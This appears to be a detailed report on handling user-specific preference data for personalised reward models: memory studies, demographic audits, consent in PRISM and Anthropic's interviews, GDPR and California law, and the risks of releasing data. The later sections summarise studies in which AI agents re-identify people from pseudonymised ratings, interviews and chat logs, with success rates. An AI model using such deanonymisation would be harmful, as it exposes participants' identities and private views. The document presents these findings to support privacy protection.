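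With ordinary instructions, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Memories seemed to help GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 but to hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their value depends heavily on the model.

Two examples from the study show why. One person asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The response with memories correctly identified "them" as a film trilogy and suggested three evenings, and the person slightly preferred it. Another person asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The response with memories recommended noon, when that person was usually most productive, but the person much preferred the response without memories.

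These figures don't measure how often memories help in everyday use, because before participants saw any pairs, an AI system screened each person's candidates and kept the 15 in which memories made the biggest difference. For many ordinary requests, memories would change little.

The researchers then trained a reward model on the 291 comparisons in which someone had called one response "much better". A language model proposed features that might explain the choices, such as length, number of headings and whether a response assumed too much about the user. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with one weight per feature and tested it on participants whose choices it had not been trained on.

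| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choose the response without memories | 55.0% |
| Skywork, an existing reward model, with access to the memories | 52.9% |
| Skywork without the memories | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge, with a list of criteria | 59.6% |
| New reward model, memory features only | 62.5% |
| New reward model, other features only | 67.0% |
| New reward model, all features | 72.8% |

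The improvement over the AI judge is large, but part of it may have little to do with memory. Headings and length had the largest weights in the reward model. For each of the three models that wrote the responses, always picking the version people usually preferred would score 64%, so the reward model could gain several points just by learning those models' styles. Adding the memory features to the others raised the score by 5.8 points, or 17 of the 291 comparisons. The reward model also uses the same weights for everyone, so scoring a response requires the person's memories but no record of their past choices.

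AI judges are a poor guide to whether memories are worth storing because they overestimate the benefit. GPT-5.2 chose the response with memories in 67% of these comparisons and Skywork in 81%, while people chose it in only 45%.

Memories are also among the most revealing records a team could hold, and they often mention other people, who never agreed to take part. The study prompted ChatGPT to leave out names and exact addresses, to write "a tech company" instead of an employer's name, and to give times of day only as broad periods. According to the paper, predicting that someone will like a personalised response is not the same as having their consent to store the information behind it.

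### Keeping demographics to check who is missing or badly served

Demographics can be worth collecting even if they never improve a prediction. Without them, a team can't tell whether older people are missing from its sample or whether its reward model works badly for them. In the PRISM experiment on choosing a model, the groups of 100 white people looked representative until the researchers measured non-white participants' satisfaction separately. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) also reports significant demographic divides in which AI responses people prefer, and calls for evaluations that account for demographics.

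An audit needs much less detail than a personal profile. Suppose a reward model predicts 66% of choices correctly overall but only 60% for people over 65. If that group has 100 people with 20 test labels each, the standard error of the 60% is about one percentage point, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten people, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Both standard errors are somewhat too low because one person's labels tend to resemble each other.

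Broad categories make the audit more reliable as well as more private. Five age bands, three genders, six ethnic groups and four levels of education make 360 combinations. With 2,000 people, that averages fewer than six per combination, and many people would be the only one in theirs. Three age bands, checked on their own, would hold several hundred people each. The team can add a few combinations chosen in advance, such as older women, in case a problem affects only them. PRISM let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into groups. A team that needs only the groups could delete the original wording. Categories can also be too broad. Most of PRISM's African participants came from one country, so results for the whole group mainly reflect that country.

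The team can also store demographics separately from the preference labels. Staff who train the reward model would see only identifiers and choices. A separate audit group would hold the age bands and other categories, receive the model's accuracy score for each person, and report averages only for groups above a minimum size, such as 50 people. An anonymous survey like Anthropic's in 2022 stores even less personal data, but it can show only which groups are missing from the annotator pool, because nobody can link the answers to the model's errors.

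Another option is to leave the data with its owners. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), 15 participants kept their personal data on their own computers and used AI agents to predict their Amazon purchases and recommend YouTube videos. They sent the researchers only performance scores and summary statistics. In a reward model audit, each device could similarly report only its owner's age band and how often the model predicted the owner's choices. All 15 participants were volunteers with their own Claude Code accounts, so the study doesn't show whether this would work for the general public.

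### What to keep

For most reward models, a sensible default is to store an identifier and past choices for training, and to store a few broad demographic categories separately for audits. It is also worth letting users write their own instructions, which they can see and edit. This roughly matches what people find acceptable. *PRISM-X* participants rated the acceptability of methods that rely on explicit input, such as ratings and stated preferences, at an average of 74 out of 100. They rated methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits at an average of 53. The sensitivity column is a judgment about what each record could reveal. Some attributes, such as religion and health, also have extra legal protection.

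| Attribute | Main use | Evidence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier alone | Linking one person's labels | Predicted ratings much better than demographics in five datasets, but no help with new people | Low at first, rising with every linked record |
| Demographics | Auditing who is missing or badly served | Usually explain little of the variation in ratings, though more on political questions | High in combination |
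| Stated preferences | A starting point for new users | Weakly correlated with judgments in conversations | Low to moderate |
| Self-written profile | Instructions the user can edit | 92% still agreed with theirs after two years, but prompts that drew on them did no better than a generic model | Moderate to high, because free text can reveal anything |
| Past choices | Learning individual tastes | Usually the best predictor of ratings, with small gains so far on preferences between responses | Moderate alone, high with the prompts |
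| Description or group number inferred from past choices | A compact substitute for the choices | Descriptions kept over 70% of the useful information, and two groups kept 51% to 60% on two datasets | Moderate for a description, lower for a group number |
| Memories from chats | Fitting a response to the person's circumstances | Won 38.7% of comparisons and lost 41.9% with ordinary instructions | Very high, and often includes other people |

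## Obtaining consent and meeting data protection duties

Before a participant makes any comparisons, the team has to explain what data it will store, who will see it and how to withdraw. This takes more care with user-specific data than with pooled data, because each participant's identifier links their prompts, choices and survey answers in one record that may stay online indefinitely.

### What PRISM participants agreed to

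Kirk and colleagues published the full text that PRISM participants read before they ticked a box to take part. An ethics committee at the University of Oxford had reviewed it. These were its main terms:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Research into people's preferences and perceptions of AI language models |
| Risks | Models might write biased, inaccurate or harmful text, which the researchers could not control |
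| Skipping questions | A "Prefer not to say" option for each set of demographic questions |
| Stopping early | Allowed at any time, with pay only for completed stages |
| Withdrawing data | By email, within 14 days of submitting it |
| Storage | Under a numeric ID, with raw data kept for three years after publication |
| Release | Public, in pseudonymised form, for future research |
| Complaints | To the researchers, who would reply within 10 working days, and then to the ethics committee |

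The text is clear about public release, probably the term that matters most to participants, but less clear about which data could identify someone. It lists demographic information and the short survey answers as potentially identifying, but not the conversations. Elsewhere in the paper, Kirk and colleagues call the conversations "highly personal" and mention views on abortion, disputes at work and intimate relationships. A careful participant might therefore have kept the survey answers vague but still revealed identifying details in the conversations.

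The stated purpose is also narrower than the permitted uses. Participants read that their data would be used for research, including a doctoral thesis. But the dataset's terms of use also let people develop AI systems with it, and the licence for the text that participants wrote allows commercial use. Someone who is happy to help a university may not want a company to train a product on their prompts. Researchers could ask about commercial training in a separate question on the consent form and leave the data of anyone who refuses out of the public release.

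The terms of use also let anyone in the dataset request removal through a contact form, and set no deadline for requests. The researchers promise to delete the entries within 30 days of verifying the person's identity. The consent text mentions none of this, so a participant who had read only that text would reasonably think that the right to withdraw ended after 14 days.

Verification can be difficult because the public files contain codes instead of names, so the person has to show which record is theirs. A team can check this only if someone has kept the link between codes and people. PRISM's link survived at least for the participants who later reread their own instructions for *PRISM-X*. Destroying the link reduces the harm from a leak, but the team may then be unable to find a record when its owner wants it deleted.

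Community Alignment came with a promise to collect anonymous data. If the data were anonymous, annotators could not withdraw their labels, because nobody could tell which labels were whose. But the dataset groups choices by annotator, and Zhang and colleagues released many of the annotators' written explanations. The labelling company presumably knew who the annotators were, because it paid them. Calling the data "pseudonymised" would be more accurate and would let annotators know that they might still be identifiable.

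### What removal can undo

Deleting a participant's data from the original files is simple. In PRISM, it means removing one row from the survey file, about six conversations, the scored responses in those conversations and the matching rows of metadata.

Withdrawn records are harder to remove from copies. PRISM is available on two public websites, and anyone who downloaded it before a removal still has the old version. Other researchers have also built new datasets from its prompts, such as the one that compared spoken and written answers. A team can ask people to register before they download the data, so it can tell them about removals, and its licence can require them to delete withdrawn records. Even then, someone with both versions can compare them and see which participant withdrew.

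A short delay before publication avoids much of this. The last PRISM participants submitted their data on 22 December 2023, so their 14-day window closed on 5 January 2024. A team that waits until the last window closes can honour every request made in time before any copies exist.

What a trained model retains from a participant depends on how the team built it. Suppose P-0412 withdraws from a reward model that gives each person weights on shared reward functions. The team can delete P-0412's weights immediately, and the model will then handle that person as a new user. But the shared functions were also trained on P-0412's labels, and removing that influence exactly requires retraining them without those labels. The median PRISM participant contributed 19 of 27,172 comparisons, or 0.07% of the data, so the retrained functions would probably be almost the same as the old ones.

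Retraining a small reward model takes much less compute than retraining an assistant. If the developer has already used the old reward model to train an assistant, replacing the reward model leaves the assistant unchanged. The developer can realistically promise to delete a participant's labels and personal weights immediately and leave their data out of the next training run, while stating plainly that existing models will still reflect that data. To keep this promise, the developer needs a record of which dataset version it used to train each model.

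### The dispute over Anthropic's interviews

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI. An AI system called Anthropic Interviewer interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) reports linking six of the scientists' interviews to specific publications, and argues that participants could reasonably have thought the release would be anonymous. The interviewer's script for the general workforce included the assurance that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". The day after the release, Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, explain the risk to participants, and ask for their consent again.

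According to Li's paper, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. Anthropic had removed some details before publication, but described this as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then changed the dataset's description to make clear that the consent covered raw transcripts. As of 8 January 2026, it had taken no further action.

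If the consent text was as explicit as Anthropic says, the company has a good point, because someone who knowingly agrees to have a raw transcript published can't expect the publisher to make it anonymous. Li notes that the full consent process is not public, so outsiders can't check how prominent the warning was. The assurance about attribution doesn't show what the scientists believed, because it comes from the script for the general workforce, and Li identified publications only from the scientists' interviews.

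However, the interview made the advice hard to follow. The AI interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, and its follow-up questions drew out more detail, so people who answered fully were likely to say something that identified their work. The same problem can arise in preference studies. PRISM asked people not to put their name, address or email in their self-description, then invited them to discuss something important to them, such as their work, religion or family.

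The team could ask for consent more clearly by showing people an invented record with the same fields as the real one, including several prompts under a single code. At the end, it could also show participants their own record and let them delete parts before submitting.

### When a record without a name is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if someone could identify them using means that are reasonably likely to be used, given factors such as cost and the available technology. Pseudonymised data can therefore still be personal data. The GDPR also applies to many organisations outside Europe that offer services to people there. Britain, where the Oxford researchers collected PRISM, has its own version of the law.

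In September 2025, the EU's highest court clarified how EU law treats pseudonymised data in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. It replaced names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled the EDPS's decision.

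In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. It held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it, so the EDPS did not need to analyse the comments further to show that they related to their writers. A preference label also expresses an opinion, so the same reasoning probably applies.

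The court also held that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. It depends on whether the holder can identify the person. Under that approach, P-0412's labels could have a different status in different hands:

| Holder | What they have | Personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| The team that collected the labels | Labels, prompts and a key to the codes | Yes |
| A university partner | Codes and choices, with no prompts and no access to the key | Probably not |
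| The same partner | Codes, choices and forty prompts about a boiler, a clinic and a school | Probably |
| Anyone who downloads a public release | Codes, choices, prompts and whatever they can find online | Yes, if they can identify P-0412 by reasonable means |

The collecting team should still tell annotators which organisations, or kinds of organisation, will receive their labels. The court assessed the duty to inform at the time of collection and from the collector's point of view. The SRB therefore had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

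The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but the court called that regulation's definition of personal data essentially identical to the GDPR's, according to *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) on the legal blog Data Protection Report. The ruling therefore matters just as much to companies and universities.

### Religion, ethnicity and political opinion

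The GDPR bans the use of some kinds of personal data unless a specific exception applies, because misuse can expose people to discrimination or worse. These kinds include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs, and data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. A team that wants to use such data needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of the exceptions.

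Explicit consent is usually the most practical exception for preference studies. It requires participants to state clearly that they agree to the use of, say, their religion for a stated purpose. PRISM's consent text named religion among the data it would collect, but participants agreed to everything with one tick. Separate boxes for sensitive questions would give better evidence of explicit consent and would let people refuse those questions without leaving the study.

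Leaving out questions about sensitive facts may not be enough, because annotators' prompts and choices can reveal the same facts. In C-184/20, a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. In that case, publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation.

The earlier choice between a religious and a secular reply to someone struggling with a loss can indicate whether an annotator is religious, whereas a choice between two letters to a landlord does not. Suppose, for illustration, that half of annotators are religious, and that religious annotators choose the religious reply 60% of the time and others 20% of the time. If an annotator chooses the religious reply once, the probability that they are religious is 75%. If they make five such choices and pick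 the religious reply in four, the probability is 98%.

User-specific data makes this inference possible because it links the five choices. A personalised reward model may also learn the pattern and store it in the weights specific to that person, even if nobody asked about religion. The risk is especially high in datasets designed to cover values and controversy, such as PRISM. A team should therefore treat such a dataset as sensitive as a whole, unless it has checked the prompts and found nothing that would reveal these facts.

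### Legal bases and the exemptions for research

Consent is only one of the GDPR's legal bases. A company can instead rely on legitimate interests if it has a legitimate interest, needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, restates these three conditions in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

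The tests of personal attributes described earlier are relevant to the second condition. If a reward model predicts choices equally well without people's ages, the developer will struggle to show that training requires them. An audit for unfair treatment could still justify collecting broad age groups.

Researchers have more freedom. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which it adopted in April as a draft for consultation, set out several exemptions:

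- Researchers can reuse data collected for another purpose without testing whether the two purposes are compatible, although they still need a legal basis.
- They can keep personal data for longer if later projects need it.
- They can ask for broad consent to an area of research when they don't yet know the exact projects, provided they add safeguards.
- They can refuse to erase data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

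An EDPB (2026) factsheet adds that the data need not have been collected for research originally, so a company might be able to study ratings it first collected to run its product.

These exemptions apply only to genuine research. The guidelines list six factors for judging this, and for-profit research by a company can qualify. A study of why annotators disagree could well qualify, but routine retraining of a commercial assistant on last month's ratings probably would not, even if people employed as researchers did it.

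A team would struggle to use the erasure exemption to refuse a single request, because losing one of PRISM's 1,500 participants would rarely make a study impossible. A refusal is easier to justify if hundreds of people leave, or if someone wants to withdraw from a published result that others need to reproduce. In the second situation, the team could keep a restricted copy for checking the result and delete the person's data from every other copy.

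Broad consent seems well suited to user-specific datasets, since nobody can list every future experiment. The EDPB also describes dynamic consent, in which participants decide about each project once its purpose is known, and says that teams can combine the two. Participant P-0412 might agree in advance to research on personalisation and later be asked to consent to a study of political views. To contact participants about new studies, the team needs to keep a link between their codes and their contact details.

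The legal basis also affects PRISM's 14-day limit. If a team relies on consent under the GDPR, people can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. But universities often rely instead on a task in the public interest, and ask for consent because research ethics requires it. The EDPB treats this kind of consent as separate from consent as a legal basis. PRISM's consent text doesn't name a legal basis, so participants couldn't tell from it whether the limit was final.

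When someone has a valid right to have their data erased, a team that made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others using it about the request. Which steps are reasonable depends on cost and available technology. Notifying registered users would be an obvious step, but the team could not find every private copy of the dataset.

### What regulators can require of a trained model

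At the request of Ireland's privacy regulator, the EDPB addressed three main questions about trained models in Opinion 28/2024: when a model counts as anonymous, how a company can justify relying on legitimate interests, and what happens if the developer trained the model unlawfully (EDPB, 2025).

A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people in its training data or extract their personal data from it. A pooled reward model is more likely to meet this standard than an assistant, because it outputs a score instead of text. But someone could still use the scores to test guesses about what was in the training data. A personalised reward model that stores a vector for each participant is much less likely to meet the standard, because each vector describes one person's tastes and the developer can look it up by participant code.

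If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, regulators can impose fines or temporary restrictions, order the erasure of some or all of the dataset, or order the developer to retrain the model, according to the law firm CMS in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* adds that erasure may be technically complex for a trained model. Under the opinion, then, deleting the source files will not always be enough, but regulators don't have to demand retraining in every case.

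Making a model anonymous can limit the consequences of a data protection breach during its development. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the developer's breach should not affect later use of the model if that use involves no personal data. Regulators can still punish the breach. The EDPB's opinion leaves out the special rules for sensitive data, so it doesn't settle what should happen to a model trained on data about people's religion without their explicit consent.

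There is no complete official test for anonymity yet. In April 2026, the EDPB announced a team to speed up work on its unfinished anonymisation guidelines (EDPB, 2026). Until they are published, it is safer to treat any dataset with persistent identifiers and free text as personal data.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, in November 2025. As of late 2026, the part that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation, so the package has not changed any of the GDPR rules described here. The part that took effect in July 2026 postponed deadlines in the AI Act.

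EU governments agreed on their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Talks between the two can begin only after that.

White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that governments rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, which the EDPB and the EDPS had also opposed. The governments' text adds an article on pseudonymisation. According to KIberblick, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people in it, but would become personal data again if that recipient passed it to someone who can. This is close to the court's reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*. This rule would make onward sharing a serious risk for a university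 that received P-0412's labels without the key.

Another new article would state that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI systems. They would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights, and people could object to the use of their data. The governments' text has an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training data incidentally. Developers would have to delete such data when they found it or, if that wasn't feasible, keep it out of the model's outputs. This exception wouldn't help a study like PRISM, because a survey question about religion collects sensitive data on purpose.

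The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) also reports that the governments want a definition of scientific research and targeted exemptions for it. The campaign group noyb objects to the AI provisions, calling them "massive loopholes" and "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The objection has some force for people who never chose to deal with an AI company, since they may not know there is anything to object to. Annotators are in a better position because the team can ask them directly for consent, and nothing in the proposal would stop it from continuing to do so.

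### How California differs

Unlike EU law, California's Consumer Privacy Act generally doesn't require a business to have a legal basis before it uses personal information. The business has to tell people what it collects, delete their information on request with some exceptions, and let them opt out of its sale. The EU bans the use of sensitive information by default, but California mostly leaves it to individuals to object, and lets them limit some uses. California's definition of sensitive information includes ethnic origin and religious beliefs but doesn't list political opinions separately.

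The act doesn't apply to de-identified data, but the business must take reasonable measures to keep the data de-identified, publicly promise not to re-identify anyone, and require recipients by contract to do the same. The act covers companies above certain size thresholds, not universities, which usually answer to ethics committees instead. A team that recruits in both places will find it simplest to give everyone the European protections.

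### Ratings given inside products

A thumbs-up in a chatbot is also a preference label, but the person who clicks it has usually never seen a consent form. The company's terms take its place. These were the main rules for consumer accounts at three companies in late 2025:

| Company | Training on ordinary chats | What happens when someone gives feedback | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Deleted chats normally go within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already separated them from the account |
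| Anthropic (Claude) | If the user's setting allows it | Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train on it, even after an opt-out | Up to five years for feedback |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, while the activity setting is on | Google may use the feedback and recent conversation, even with the setting off | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

Companies revise such terms often, so a developer should store the version that applied alongside each rating. Business accounts generally have stricter terms.

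In each case, giving feedback can override an earlier choice to keep chats out of training. The companies can reasonably argue that a rating is useless without the response it refers to, and that sending feedback is a deliberate act. But someone who clicks a thumbs-up to say thanks may not expect to share earlier messages in the chat, such as ones about a clinic. The interface could show which messages it will send and offer to send only the last one.

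Retention rules also affect whether a company can use ratings for personalisation. Anthropic has said that it separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google keeps reviewed chats apart from the user's account. This protects people from casual snooping by staff, but it turns user-specific data into pooled data. It can also make withdrawal harder. Google warns users that deleting their activity doesn't delete chats that reviewers have seen, because it no longer connects those chats to the account.

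A product that learns a personal reward model has to keep each user's ratings linked to that user, so it needs a clearer agreement than a line in the general terms. Users should be able to turn on personalisation separately from shared training, because a person might let an assistant learn that they like casual letters but refuse to let the company train other people's assistants on the same ratings. Users should also be able to see what the model has stored about them and delete it.

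The agreement should also cover a change of owner. After Character.AI, an AI companion chat service, went bankrupt in October 2026, it announced that its user data would move to the platform's buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

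## Releasing data without exposing the people in it

A team that publishes user-specific data usually starts by replacing names with codes, but the remaining survey answers, labels and prompts can still identify someone.

### Counting the combinations in PRISM

For their analysis, Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's participants into six age bands, three genders, six ethnic groups, five religious groups and nine regions of birth. Leaving aside people who preferred not to answer, the number of possible combinations is

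6 × 3 × 6 × 5 × 9 = 4,860.

PRISM has 1,500 participants, and there are more than three times as many combinations. Most combinations are therefore empty, though some contain many people. The largest groups for the five attributes are men, people aged 25 to 34, white people, people with no religion and people born in the United States. If the attributes were independent, about 19 participants would belong to all five groups. But the 31 Muslim participants could fall into any of 972 combinations of the other four attributes, so many of them are probably the only person in theirs.

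The public files contain much more detail than these groups. Adding education, employment, marital status and English proficiency brings the number of possible combinations above five million. The files also give each person's exact country of birth, and 23 participants are the only person from their country. Participants described their ethnicity in 264 different ways and their religion in 137. Each of the 1,500 wrote a different description of their values.

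Quasi-identifiers, such as age and region, are facts that don't name anyone but that other people may know and that can single someone out when combined. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least *k* records. With a *k* of 5, someone who knew all of P-0412's quasi-identifiers would find at least five matching records and couldn't tell which one was P-0412's. They could still learn P-0412's answer to a sensitive question if all the matching records contained the same answer. PRISM's public files have a *k* of 1, because country of birth alone singles out 23 people.

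Someone who is the only match in a dataset can still be hard to identify. Britain has many Asian Christian women aged 35 to 44, so a stranger who finds one in PRISM doesn't know who she is. The risk comes mainly from people who already know that she took part, such as a partner or colleague. More precise facts can single people out in a whole country. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that the combination of ZIP code, gender and date of birth is unique for about 87% of Americans. PRISM includes neither postcodes nor dates of birth.

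### What happened with Netflix ratings

Preferences can identify people too. Netflix published the dated film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, with codes in place of names, for a contest to predict what people would like. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that someone who knew between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings could often find that subscriber's record or narrow the search to a few, even if the dates were off by two weeks and some of the ratings were wrong. The researchers used ratings on a public film website to find the Netflix records of known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences.

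This worked because each subscriber had rated only a tiny share of all films, usually including some obscure ones. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the dataset was even similar to theirs.

K-anonymity, which makes each record match several others, doesn't solve this problem. It requires the publisher to decide in advance which facts outsiders might know, but an outsider might know any of the film ratings. It would also mean erasing most of the unusual ratings, which make up the bulk of the data. Changing the ratings at random doesn't work well either, because changes large enough to hide people would make the data useless for prediction. Personalising a reward model involves the same conflict, because it depends on the unusual preferences that make a person recognisable.

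AI agents, language models that can use tools such as web search and code, have made this kind of matching easier. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix test with groups of 1,000 subscribers. Given two ratings with errors added, an agent built on GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time and one built on Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the 2008 method. With eight ratings, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time. Finding one record among 1,000 is easier than among 500,000, but the agents needed only general instructions in plain language, while the older method took specialist work to design.

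### How revealing preference labels are on their own

People post film ratings under their own names, but hardly anyone posts which of two AI responses they preferred. To identify someone from preference labels alone, an outsider would need a second set of that person's labels on the same responses, perhaps from a leaked product log.

Even then, noise in the labels gives some protection when records are short. Suppose 2,000 people judge the same 20 comparisons, opinion on each is evenly split, and people repeat their own choices 68% of the time, as in the memory study. A second set of P-0412's labels would match about 14 of the 20 in P-0412's record. About 115 other people would match at least 14 by chance, so the outsider couldn't tell which record was P-0412's. With 200 comparisons, P-0412 would match on about 136, and almost certainly nobody else would match on that many.

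### What recent studies found about text

Text is usually a bigger risk than labels, because people mention facts that also appear on public websites. Only 24 scientists in the Anthropic collection mentioned published work, and Li linked the interviews of six of them to publications. A thesis identifies the interviewee because it has one author, while a paper narrows the search to its co-authors. Each attempt to link an interview cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

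Being identified could harm these scientists. Some had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills, and others had described uses of AI that might break a journal's rules. Li adds that the risk of identification may grow after the data is released, as participants publish work that was unfinished when they were interviewed.

Lermen and Carlini (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, also identified participants in these interviews and matched users across film discussion groups on Reddit. The Reddit matching resembles the Netflix case, but it relied on ordinary written comments instead of a table of ratings.

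Real interviews come without the participants' names, so researchers can't measure exactly how often a system identifies the right person. Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people. These people had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities and linked to web pages about themselves. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the interviews, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. The best five of the 15 systems tested each identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the people. Three models without web access identified 15% to 28%, using only what they had learned in training.

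Wen and Li then edited 143 interviews that at least one system had identified, and tested 12 systems on each version:

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names, places and similar terms masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Same masking, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Passages that a trained model marked as risky removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
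| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After the masking, at least one of the 12 systems still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. A job title, a project and a time period can together identify someone even if the text contains no names. False details worked better, and no system identified the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. But some systems treated the contradictions as transcription errors and relied on the details that remained true.

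### How far the interview results carry over to prompts

A dataset like PRISM would probably have a much lower re-identification rate than 48%, because everyone in AgentDoxx had a public profile online and the interviews asked about their work. Even within this group, the systems confidently and correctly named 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors, whose credits overlap with many other people's.

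In the 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, Wen and Li found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up in repeated runs. They couldn't confirm these matches without the true identities, and their strict test may have missed others. If the same share applied to PRISM, about 50 people would be matched.

PRISM's prompts average only 13 words, but the dataset links all the prompts from each participant. A typical participant wrote about 250 words of prompts, 170 of feedback and 90 about themselves and their ideal assistant, or about 500 in total. An AgentDoxx interview has about 800. Much of the PRISM text is about recipes or politics rather than facts that a search engine could match to a person. However, the dataset also links each participant's text to their demographics, and some of the conversations are very personal. Ko and colleagues also report that agents identified specific people from anonymised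 chat logs, which resemble preference data more closely than interviews do.

### Automatic checks and human review

Before releasing PRISM, Kirk and colleagues ran software that searches for phone numbers and email addresses on the 38,183 texts that participants had written. They read all 167 texts it flagged and found no personal information, so the check removed no training data for the reward model. But this software wouldn't detect the mention of an employer, a rare illness or a description of a neighbour, and the researchers' manual review covered only the flagged texts.

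Reading everything would be feasible. At 250 words a minute, one person could read all the participants' own writing in about 48 hours, and the AI responses, which often repeat details from the prompts, in another 400. By comparison, the participants spent about 1,750 hours on the study.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a more thorough procedure for releasing its data. Software first screens for names and other identifiers. Reviewers then read each participant's complete record, because details that are harmless alone may identify someone when combined. They replace names with consistent placeholders, so the same friend is "Person 1" in a memory, a prompt and both responses. They also make exact dates, places and job details vaguer where a combination could identify someone, and apply the same rules to other people mentioned in the memories.

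This editing can change the reason for a preference. Replacing Mr Hall's name in a letter to a landlord makes no difference. But suppose someone chose a response because it recommended a clinic on their street. If both the street and the clinic become "a place in the city", the choice no longer makes sense, and a reward model would learn from a label that looks arbitrary. Replacing true details with false ones would be worse, since the preferred response might then appear to ignore the user's situation. The procedure withholds such comparisons instead of releasing them with misleading labels. This probably affects personalisation most, because the responses that best fit someone's circumstances are the most likely to contain revealing details.

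*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* acknowledges that even this procedure doesn't make personal stories anonymous. The AgentDoxx results support that caution, although Wen and Li tested only automatic edits, not careful human review.

### Coarser categories and fewer fields

Grouping people more broadly makes fewer of them unique. Three age bands, three genders and nine regions make 81 combinations, with an average of about 19 PRISM participants in each. But PRISM has only 21 non-binary participants, who are divided among 27 possible combinations. To reach a *k* of 5, where at least five people share each combination, a team would have to merge most of them with another gender or leave their gender blank.

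Merging demographic categories has little effect on a reward model, because demographics usually add little to its predictions, but it limits an audit much more, because auditors can no longer check how well the model serves each of the merged groups. A private audit that keeps the detailed categories, like the one described earlier, would avoid some of this loss. Coarser categories also don't protect free text, because anyone who recognises a participant's description of their values can find the record however broad the age bands are.

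Some fields can be removed with almost no loss of useful information. PRISM's files record, to the second, when each person finished the survey and each conversation. Someone who knew when a friend had taken part could use these times to find the friend's record. Modeling how preferences change requires only the order of the conversations and the rough gaps between them, so a team could instead publish the number of days since each person's first conversation.

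A team could also split a long record among several codes. If P-0412's 40 prompts were split among four codes, with ten prompts each, the boiler, the clinic and the school might no longer appear under the same code. Splitting records would hurt methods that learn from long histories. It would also fail if each part carried the same detailed survey answers, because anyone could use those answers to rejoin the parts.

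### Bans and controlled access

PRISM's terms forbid people who use the dataset from trying to identify participants. The ban doesn't reduce the data available for training a reward model, and it gives the researchers grounds to act against a university or company that breaks it. It does little to stop someone who downloads the files anonymously, and Kirk and colleagues accept that a risk remains.

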